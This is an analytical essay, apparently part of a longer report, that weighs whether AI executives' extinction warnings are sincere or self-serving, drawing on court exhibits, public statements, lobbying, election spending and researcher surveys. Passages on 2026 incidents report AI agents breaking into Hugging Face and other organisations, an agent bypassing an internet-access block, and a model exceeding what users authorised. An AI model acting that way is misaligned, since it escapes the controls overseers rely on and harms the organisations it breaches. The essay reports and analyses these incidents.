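Nearly everything by Altman in the published exhibits is a message to Musk. By May 2015 Musk had been warning about AI in public for months and had donated to the Future of Life Institute, so anyone who wanted his money would have known what to write. Altman did want it, and in October 2015 he suggested that Musk commit $100 million and asked whether he could add another $30 million over five years.

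People who worked with Altman have given the objection some support. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described him as somebody who would tell one person one thing and another the complete opposite. Altman could also flatter Musk when he needed to. In February 2023, while Musk was attacking OpenAI in public, Altman texted him, "You're my hero". Fortune (2026) quotes this message and Altman's complaint that the attacks hurt.

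Altman would very likely have sent the email of May 2015 whether he believed what it said or was flattering its recipient. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that the chance is 90 per cent if he believed it and 70 per cent if he was flattering. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, and a reader who began at even odds that Altman meant it should raise the probability only to 56 per cent.

But Altman had published the same fear on his blog that February, three months before he wrote to Musk. A public post would have been a roundabout way to court one donor, and it might have put off other people whose help he needed. The post makes it less likely that Altman was flattering Musk, but it doesn't rule that out, because Musk's views were already famous.

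The objection also doesn't apply to everyone. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk something he plainly did not want to hear, and Musk had no donor to please when he promised his time. At most, the objection supports a modest version of the amplification claim, in which a founder found an old fear useful for raising money and used it in private, on a man who already had that fear.

### Testimony and verdict

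The founders' testimony is weaker evidence than what they wrote at the time, because they had lawyers to prepare them, knew that reporters were in the room, and had enormous sums at stake. Musk testified that it is "not OK to steal a charity". Altman testified that Musk had abandoned OpenAI and jeopardised its mission, and "didn't really care about the things I thought he cared about". Each man defended OpenAI's original purpose and accused the other of not believing in it. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was honest, Altman said, "I believe so", and then changed his answer to yes.

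Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned for years about people losing control of AI, testified on the same day that Brockman faced questions about his journal. Russell wasn't one of OpenAI's founders, so his opinion of the danger isn't evidence of what Altman or Musk believed in 2015, though it may be a good reason to worry.

The jury reached its verdict on May 18 after less than two hours. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, all nine members of the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed his claims. Bloomberg Tax's *Elon Musk Loses Case Against Sam Altman Over OpenAI's Overhaul* (2026) quotes her as saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case*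 (2026) noted that a separate question about whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law remained open. Musk said he would appeal and complained, correctly, that nobody had ruled on the merits. The court did not decide whether the founders had betrayed their mission or had ever believed in it.

### What the lawyers had reason to look for

Lawyers chose these exhibits to win a case about a charity. Both sides needed the original mission to have been real, Musk because he accused Altman of betraying it and OpenAI because it claimed to be still pursuing it. Neither side would have gained from showing that all the founders had invented their fears together.

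On the other hand, Musk had at one stage accused OpenAI's leaders of fraud, and his lawyers had OpenAI's internal papers to search. They would have wanted a message in which Altman laughed about the danger behind Musk's back, but The Verge's list doesn't include one. That is modest evidence that Altman didn't write such a message, and weaker evidence about what he thought.

A reader of *OpenAI Email Archives* noticed that a sentence by Sutskever about a non-solicitation agreement is worded differently in the court's copy and the one OpenAI posted on its website. The sentence doesn't bear on motives, but the discrepancy is a reason to quote from the court's copies where possible.

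The file covers only OpenAI. No comparable archive is public for DeepMind or Anthropic, and Hassabis appears in the exhibits mainly as described by competitors who feared him. Most of the revealing letters also date from 2015 to 2018, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell. The amplification claim is mainly about the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and especially about the open letter of May 2023. Messages the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic sent to their colleagues that month would test the claim much better than anything Altman sent to Musk in 2015.

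## What companies say in public and what they lobby for

Nobody outside the AI companies has seen what their chief executives wrote to one another in 2023, so the evidence for the years since ChatGPT's release comes mostly from what the companies did in public. If the amplification claim is right, we would expect the companies to spread the fear of extinction most where they have most to gain, and to ask for laws that also benefit them.

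### How a warning could pay

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the ways critics think technology companies benefit from talk of extinction. They argue that it attracts investors by making products sound powerful, attracts staff by making the work sound important, and draws attention away from present problems such as copyright and surveillance.

Critics think talk of extinction can also shape the law. Frightened governments may seek advice from the executives who seem to understand the danger, or pass rules so burdensome that only large companies can afford to follow them. A company may also look responsible by asking for regulation of future AI systems while its current products escape regulation.

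Bristow and his co-authors didn't measure any of these effects, and they withheld some of their references because they considered the subject sensitive, so their list is best read as a set of hypotheses. They add that news organisations profit from the same talk, and that sincerely worried academics can serve corporate interests without meaning to.

Most of these suspicions date from May 2023, when more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told the magazine that the signatories were like people who shout "hold me back!", but that most of them meant well. A critic in Fortune (2024)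 complained that none of the technology leaders who signed appeared to have slowed down.

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, suggests another way a warning could benefit an AI company in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times. Studies going back to the 1940s found that speakers persuade educated or sceptical audiences better if they admit the weaknesses of their case. An executive who volunteers that his product is dangerous may therefore be more convincing when he praises it.

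In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that companies can sell AI by warning that it could cause human extinction. He imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave oven that paralyses the customer's family and has a 2 to 25 per cent chance of destroying the human race, a range taken from figures Altman and Amodei have given for AI. Smith thinks the executives' fears are sincere, because the founders who seem most worried, Amodei and Musk, have pushed harder for a pause than Altman, who has named a lower risk.

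Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that software capable of wiping out civilisation sounds capable of handling work emails. His own research fits this argument poorly. The themes he describes in more than seventy AI commercials are entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and the commercials encourage viewers to let AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter.

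AI companies discuss extinction in essays and interviews but leave it out of their commercials. ExxonMobil, by contrast, expressed its doubts about climate change more in its advertisements than anywhere else. A company chooses every word of a commercial and pays to broadcast it, so if fear sold subscriptions, an AI company would probably have tried it in one. But commercials target ordinary customers, and warnings might still influence investors or governments.

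### What the richest technology companies say

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely tested whether fear of extinction helps to sell AI. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and all of them had done well in the two years since ChatGPT's release. The chip company Nvidia had grown about eightfold. If the fear helped sales, the heads of these companies should have been spreading it.

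Lovely collected public statements by the companies' leaders and found that only one current head, Musk, had said explicitly that AI might end humanity. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, or arriving quickly. Jeff Bezos, the chairman of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, praised AI at length in his April 2024 letter to shareholders but didn't mention extinction, although warnings about it are supposed to excite shareholders. When a television interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction, he called for regulation and didn't answer the question.

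A few statements don't fit this pattern as well. Sundar Pichai of Google said in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity would at some point lose control of it. Nadella had said that February that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the statement about extinction. Lovely also chose the quotations himself, and an executive who says nothing may be worried but keeping quiet on legal advice. Even so, the comparison is strong evidence against the idea that the technology industry as a whole markets AI through fear of extinction, because the companies with the most money at stake mostly told people not to worry.

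By September 2026, executives were disagreeing in public. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and other executives had to say whether they agreed. TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026) and Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* collect their replies. The table lists these replies beside earlier statements.

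| Executive | Main business | Up to 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AI chips | AI works no differently from a microwave oven | No chance that the world ends in 2030, and no need for new laws |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Advertising | Fears are "hysterical"; later, nothing due within a year comes close to such risks | Each company should set its own safe pace |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Not worried about general AI | AI that isn't under human control is not worth pursuing, but a handful of companies can't be in charge |
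| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI models | Signed the 2023 statement | Amodei is pointing in the right direction |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Rockets, satellites and AI models | AI could end humanity | "Dario is right" |

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's position has shifted the most. *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026) reports that he welcomed "deliberate pacing" but also said that customers should not depend on a single supplier of models. The latter view suits Microsoft's business, since it sells customers a choice of models.

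Most of the other answers are also convenient for the people giving them. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, found that the Western companies building the most advanced models favoured a slowdown, while supporters of open-weight models (which anyone may download and run) were much less keen. Huang sells chips to nearly everybody, so slower development would presumably mean fewer orders.

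Huang nevertheless made the most direct accusation about motives. He told CBS News that the warnings made no sense to him coming from the people who gave them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", then said he didn't know what the reasons were (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). The same suspicion applies to Huang, because AI has made his company the most valuable in the world. A critic of the industry who quotes him against Amodei is relying on someone with at least as much to gain.

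### What Altman and Amodei have said since 2015

The two men most often accused of spreading fear for profit have both changed their emphasis several times, so we can check whether they warned more when it was profitable.

| Period | Altman | Amodei | Their companies' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Not yet running a company | OpenAI needed donors and researchers |
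| 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us"; signs the extinction statement | Signs it too; puts a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent | ChatGPT was a success and governments were planning rules |
| Late 2023–2024 | Doesn't think everyone will go extinct | Writes a long essay on AI's benefits | Both were raising billions of dollars |
| Early 2026 | Proposes policies for lost jobs | Writes a long essay on AI's dangers, including loss of control | Anthropic raised $30 billion in February, OpenAI $122 billion in March |
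| September 2026 | A 10 per cent chance of killing everybody is unacceptable | Companies must slow down | Anthropic was preparing to sell shares; OpenAI had put its sale off |

In June 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The following year he told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold and a piece of land in Big Sur to prepare for disasters such as an attack by AI. OpenAI had no investors for such remarks to put off, only donors, and the most important of them already agreed with him.

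Altman's statements were most alarming in the first half of 2023, although even then they depended on the audience. In January he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May, when a Senate committee asked him under oath for his worst fears, he said the technology could "go quite wrong" but didn't mention extinction. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction risk. A company using fear to win favourable rules would want to frighten legislators, so his Senate answer fits that theory poorly. It fits better with Coxon's description of executives who moderate their language to sound reasonable.

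The warnings then faded. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and expected "the best world ever". His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* names no danger except labour-market upheaval. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion the following month. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* that October, partly to correct his reputation as a pessimist, and in November he told an interviewer that the last thing anyone wanted was to slow down economic progress. In April 2026, weeks after OpenAI completed a far larger funding round, Olson, who thinks fear is a sales pitch, wrote that such warnings had gone out of fashion and that executives were now talking about jobs and hacking.

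OpenAI therefore raised its largest sums while its chief executive was saying little about extinction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction attracts investors. A commenter on Lovely's article proposed a different theory about self-interest that fits better, in which Altman warned about extinction when OpenAI needed idealistic donors and recruits, and stopped once it had a business that alarm could damage. If the theory is right, Altman's opportunism has reduced the number of warnings since 2023.

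Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes autonomous AI that might destroy or enslave humanity. Anthropic raised $30 billion a month later, so the warning evidently didn't put investors off. The timing doesn't show whether it attracted them, because Anthropic's sales were growing very fast and would have attracted them anyway.

Both men returned to the subject in September 2026, just as Anthropic was preparing its share sale. OpenAI's agents had by then broken into Hugging Face, which Amodei described as the pivotal event. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that he thought a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year if companies didn't give more time to safeguards. That forecast is specific enough to be tested by September 2027. Anthropic's official assessment of AI risk was much milder,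 though the company had raised it in August from "very low" to "low", according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI*. The two can be consistent if the rating is about existing models and Amodei's essay is about the next ones.

Executives have abandoned another alarming message. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* reports that they told workers for more than three years after ChatGPT's release that AI was coming for their jobs, then abruptly stopped in 2026. If frightening claims about AI's power sell software, this claim should have sold it best, since employers would pay a great deal for a machine that does an employee's work. The executives may have changed their minds when the jobs didn't disappear, or they may have stopped because people had started to hate them. Either way, they didn't treat the message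 as too profitable to give up.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

Critics also point to models that companies described as too dangerous for general release. The first well-known example is GPT-2, a program that continues a piece of text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam.

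On the marketing interpretation, OpenAI made a modest program sound formidable by withholding it. The publicity was well timed, since OpenAI created its for-profit arm the next month and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Olson writes that when the company eventually released the software, nothing happened except that people grew more curious about what OpenAI was building.

GPT-2 could write several paragraphs that stayed on one subject, which earlier programs rarely managed. It was easy to copy, and two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own version by August. OpenAI released progressively larger versions over nine months, ending with the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for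 the version half its size, which was already public.

The harm OpenAI warned about did not appear even after the full release, so holding the model back does not explain its absence, and OpenAI overestimated the danger of this particular program. The company was more wrong about the timing than the kind of harm, since machine-written spam and fake articles became common once much better models were available. Many researchers accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt, though in 2019 that would have been hard to tell from an honest mistake. None of the harms OpenAI named involved machines escaping human control.

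### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too dangerous for general release. The model had found previously unknown security flaws in operating systems, browsers and other programs. An attacker could use some of these flaws to shut down or take over servers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could repair their software before the model became widely available.

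Olson compares this with GPT-2. She mentions the announcement's slick video and Anthropic's planned share sale, but admits that without any insight into the model, it was difficult to judge how far the company was exaggerating.

Better evidence has appeared since then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can finish half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Those tasks test general software skill rather than hacking. But in July Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5, a later model, was one of three models that had broken into real organisations during badly configured security tests. A harmful software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems,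 according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Anthropic is the source for its own incidents, so a determined sceptic could call them advertising too. However, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to his country's critical infrastructure in a government outlet (reported by TimesLIVE). He may have wanted a bigger budget, but he had no reason to promote Anthropic.

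The claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable has held up much better than the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous. This doesn't prove that Anthropic withheld it only for safety. By withholding it, the company could also sell a scarce product to rich customers, save computing power and look responsible. The announcement was again about people misusing a tool, so the case supports the view that AI companies can profit from talking about danger, but offers very little evidence on whether they profit from talking about extinction.

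### The laws they opposed

A company that wanted fear to bring it favourable rules would also have to lobby for those rules. Altman promised Musk in 2015 that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", and at the Senate hearing in May 2023 he proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. Licensing is the classic way for established firms to keep out newcomers, so this proposal is the best single piece of evidence for the claim that companies amplified extinction fears to get favourable regulation. However, Altman also said the rules should leave small start-ups alone.

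Meanwhile, the European Union was writing a law, the AI Act, and OpenAI worked to weaken it. In 2022 the company told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023, days after the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took this back almost immediately. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was influential in a failed attempt to exclude general-purpose models from the law.

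Altman's explanation was at least consistent. He told a software company that spring that he wanted regulation of future models, and that regulating or banning the existing ones would be a big mistake. In November 2023 he said that heavy regulation might be unnecessary for the next couple of generations of models. Critics had predicted that companies would welcome rules for hypothetical systems and resist rules for the ones they sell, but someone who believes the danger lies in future systems would take the same position.

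California's Senate Bill 1047 was a test of whether Altman meant what he had said about future models, because it was close to the law he had asked for. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and dealt with catastrophes, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and they could have been sued over certain disasters. The bill would have left most of OpenAI's existing products alone.

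OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill and, after getting many of them, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, though it would have applied to his company xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

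This counts heavily against the idea that the industry stirred up fear to get regulation. It counts less against Andreessen's theory about newcomers, because the bill's cost threshold spared most of them. But in May 2025 Altman told another Senate hearing that making companies obtain government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous". That was very nearly the licensing he had proposed two years earlier, and someone whose warnings were meant to create a barrier against competitors would be unlikely to give it up so readily.

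OpenAI reversed itself again in September 2026, when it called for mandatory national safety requirements, with independent assessments and incident reports, and for shared measures of how close AI is to improving itself. Huang told CBS that AI companies were implicitly asking for relief from existing laws rather than for more laws. The proposals that Boston 25 News describes don't include such relief, but he may be partly right about one of them. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so a coordinated slowdown would probably need the government's permission.

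### Election money

Since 2025, both sides of the argument over regulation have put large sums into American elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers were Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single, light set of national rules in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state politics.

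That same month, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action. The group supports politicians who want safeguards on AI, and it opposes federal attempts to override state laws without strong national rules to replace them.

On those figures, the side that wanted lighter rules had about $190 million, more than nine times the $20 million on Anthropic's side. The comparison is rough, because Leading the Future's figure is money raised, Meta's is planned spending, and both sides have other donors. Brockman gave as a private citizen, but he was at OpenAI when Altman signed the extinction statement, and he is spending large sums to defeat politicians who act on such warnings.

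A company could want the fear without the regulation, because a dangerous product may excite investors even if no law ever restrains it. But fear tends to produce laws. As early as 2014, according to *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg wanted Musk to tone down his warnings because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies such as Facebook would do the world harm. Executives who spread alarm would be creating the pressure for laws that they then spend heavily to block.

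Anthropic's $20 million fits both its stated beliefs and its interests. Rules would cost it money, but it already does much of what the proposed laws would require, so its rivals would have to change more to comply. It has also advertised itself as the careful company since its founders left OpenAI.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

For years, the obvious reply to an executive who warned of extinction was that he hadn't slowed down. That reply was fair when a critic made it in Fortune in 2024, but it became less fair in the summer of 2026.

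On August 18 OpenAI said that after the attack on Hugging Face it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside security tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a block on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India gave the bypass as the reason in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the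 summer.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions had commercial drawbacks. Pausing a training run leaves expensive computers idle, and an unreleased model earns nothing while competitors release theirs. The public learned of the shelved model from a newspaper report, not from a launch video like the one that accompanied Mythos Preview.

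But companies could have paused without believing that AI might cause extinction. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, hearings and perhaps criminal charges. A model that goes beyond its instructions is also a defective product, which business customers would reject. Zuckerberg, who opposes a coordinated slowdown, says companies already face "significant liability" and can be trusted to hold back dangerous models for that reason. On his account, the pauses show ordinary prudence. The August pause was also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after lifting its last restrictions on training.

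The pauses are therefore decent evidence that the companies find their models hard to control, which is one part of the extinction concern, but weak evidence that the executives expect the other parts to come true.

OpenAI's postponed share sale is weaker still, although Altman gave safety as the main reason for it. In June, when SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply, the New York Times reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027 (Business Today, *2026 public debut*). In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would be public in 2027, or possibly sooner if business went especially well, and that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility (Financial Express, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, 2026). Altman had very probably decided to wait before Coxon wrote anything. He may well have been worried too,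 but he presented a delay that was likely anyway as a sacrifice for safety. This is the clearest example from 2026 of an AI executive using the danger to improve his company's image.

Anthropic made no such sacrifice and planned to begin marketing its shares as early as mid-October. A critic will see Amodei's September essay as part of the preparations for the sale. Another possible explanation is legal. American law lets shareholders sue a company whose prospectus left out an important risk, so a chief executive who fears a catastrophe is safer if he says so before they invest. Neither explanation accounts for his asking the whole industry to improve its products more slowly when he was about to sell shares to investors counting on those products' growth.

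Amodei and Altman also promised to give outside evaluators offices, laptops and access like an employee's. This promise will be a useful test of the companies' sincerity. It is easy to keep at first, but evaluators who find a problem could embarrass a company at a very bad time, and a company that only wanted good publicity would try to limit what they see.

### When only a few companies gain

Lovely's comparison shows that most technology companies don't gain from warnings about extinction, or don't think they do. The critics' best reply is that their argument only requires one or two companies to gain, which could happen even if the warnings hurt all the others.

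A company could gain from warnings about AI even if they shrink the market. In an invented example, a company has 20 per cent of a market of 100 units and builds its reputation on warnings. These frighten some customers away from AI, and the market shrinks to 95 units. But the remaining customers want the most careful supplier, so the company's share rises to 25 per cent. Its sales rise from 20 units to 23.75, or about 19 per cent, while its rivals' combined sales fall from 80 to 71.25, or about 11 per cent. The rivals would call the warnings irresponsible, and Huang and Zuckerberg do say similar things.

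This reply explains several facts that count against the broader claim: the industry is divided, the companies with the most advanced models support a slowdown that would also bind their competitors, and Anthropic funds efforts to get stricter rules while Brockman and Meta fund efforts to get lighter ones. Smith, who believes the executives are sincere, similarly says each company is really telling people that its version of the product is less likely to kill them.

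Musk may also have had a commercial motive. In March 2023 he signed the letter that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, and he registered his own AI company the same month. A pause for the leading laboratories would have helped a new company catch up. But he had been giving the same warnings since 2014, when they brought him no commercial benefit, and he continued after his company had a competitive model.

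The reply fits Anthropic best and OpenAI worst, since OpenAI warned least when it was furthest ahead and had the most to gain from freezing the race. Even for Anthropic, the reply holds only if customers conclude from the warnings that Claude is the safe choice. Some of the company's messages encourage that conclusion, but Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for a superintelligence does not.

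Most critics who fall back on this reply began by claiming that the AI industry uses fear of extinction to sell AI. They are now making the smaller claim that one company may use that fear to distinguish itself from the others. That could be true of Anthropic, and it could be worth a great deal of money. But Anthropic would still be going against most of its industry, which has spent far more on persuading people that there is nothing to fear.

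## Surveys, experiments and counts of news coverage

Anonymous surveys of researchers can test implications of the amplification claim because respondents have nobody to impress, unlike a chief executive who warns of extinction on a company's behalf. If the claim is right, people with more money at stake in AI should report more fear of it, and that fear should have grown after companies began to talk about extinction.

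### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

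Researchers had to suppose that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 AI Impacts has also asked how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some randomly chosen respondents get a version about people's inability to control advanced AI, and this version is the closest to the extinction concern. In 2023 others got a version limited to the next 100 years.

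| Survey | Researchers who answered | Response rate | Median, "extremely bad" outcome | Median, extinction or disempowerment | Median, the same through loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352, from two conferences | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 5% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Summer 2022 | 738, from the same two | 17% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| October 2023 | 2,778, from six conferences and journals | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
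| December 2024 | 1,580, from the same six | 10% | Not given | 10% | Not given |

The respondent numbers for the first three surveys are also in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. Researchers plainly noticed AI's progress, because their forecast for machines that outdo people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But they did not become more afraid. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. AI Impacts invited a wider group in 2023, but researchers who had published at the original two conferences answered much as the others did.

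This is good evidence that AI researchers did not learn to fear AI from executives, but weaker evidence about everyone else. Researchers are probably the people least likely to take their opinions on AI from a chief executive's interviews, and a critic could fairly reply that the executives were addressing investors and politicians.

The median did double by December 2024, when Altman had largely stopped talking about extinction, but the change is smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when very few people change their minds. In 2023, 47 per cent of those who got the general question answered 10 per cent or more, compared with 51 per cent of those who got the question about control. That difference was enough to put the first median at 5 per cent and the second at 10. With all three versions of the question pooled, the share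 of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance rose from about 47 per cent in 2023 to 51 per cent in 2024. The mean answer to the general question rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

The 2023 medians are also inconsistent if taken literally. The median for catastrophe through loss of control was higher than the median for AI catastrophe of all kinds, which includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the figures are clearly rough.

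### How much the surveys measure

The question about extinction also covers permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that many respondents may not have had literal extinction in mind. Researchers also worry more about other dangers. In 2023, 86 per cent thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any danger on the list. In 2024, 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A researcher with a different main concern can still put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent.

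In 2023, 55 per cent of surveyed researchers said that concerns about AI's future risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research.

Other surveys have found lower numbers. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that in 2019, 524 researchers from the same two conferences gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2 per cent. They also cite an experiment in which ordinary college graduates estimated the danger from AI in two formats, and their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million.

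The usual objection to the AI Impacts surveys is that worried people are more likely to answer, but committed worriers did not produce the 2023 result. The invitation that year described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid $50 for each completed survey, and 95 per cent of those who began it finished. Only about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or not at all about the subject, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent. However, 85 per cent of the people invited never answered, and nobody can be sure what they think.

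Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both depend heavily on money from men who own shares in Anthropic, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the FAQ, Grace replies that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please a funder. But the money may be easy to find because funders already worry about extinction from AI, so this is not very reassuring. A better answer is that her team registered its plans for the 2023 survey in advance and published the questions and the anonymised data.

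### Do people in industry worry more?

AI Impacts checked in 2023 whether various groups differed. Its FAQ reports that academic and industry researchers both gave medians of at least 5 per cent, but doesn't give the two figures separately. This result rules out that only one group is worried, but the median could still be 5 per cent in universities and 10 per cent in companies, or the reverse.

The claims predict different results for a fuller comparison. If companies spread the concern and their own staff absorb it, fear should be highest at the companies that warn most, and academics should become as worried later. The invention claim also predicts that company staff worried before academics, and that the researchers who worried earliest name a company or its chief as their source. If early donors' money produced the concern, it should be highest among the researchers they funded. The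 rewriting claim predicts nothing about probabilities. If a stake in AI makes people complacent, as critics of tobacco and oil companies would expect, industry researchers should worry less than academics.

Even a clear difference wouldn't reveal a motive. People who already fear AI may join a company to make it safer. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Company researchers may also have seen unreleased models that frightened them. But optimists may go into industry because they want to build things. A simple comparison of employers can't separate these explanations from the influence of pay and shares.

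A better study would ask doctoral students how likely AI is to cause human extinction, once before they choose a job and again two years later. If those who join AI companies give a median of 15 per cent both times, while those who stay in universities give 5, the more worried students must have chosen the companies. If both groups start at 5 and only the company employees rise to 15, something about the job, perhaps the money or what they learned there, changed their minds. Comparing colleagues who see the same models but own very different amounts of stock would help separate those two explanations. The study should also ask where each person first heard the idea that AI could cause extinction.

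It would need many people from the leading companies, and the AI Impacts surveys probably don't have many. Portfolio reports that these researchers are likely to be underrepresented because their employers publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

A 2022 forecasting project, which Grace and colleagues also cite, offers the critics some support. It asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3 per cent, while the median for the superforecasters, who did not have careers in AI, was 0.38 per cent. But the AI experts were only part of a group of 59 that also included specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and they differed from the superforecasters in knowledge and habits of thought as well as income.

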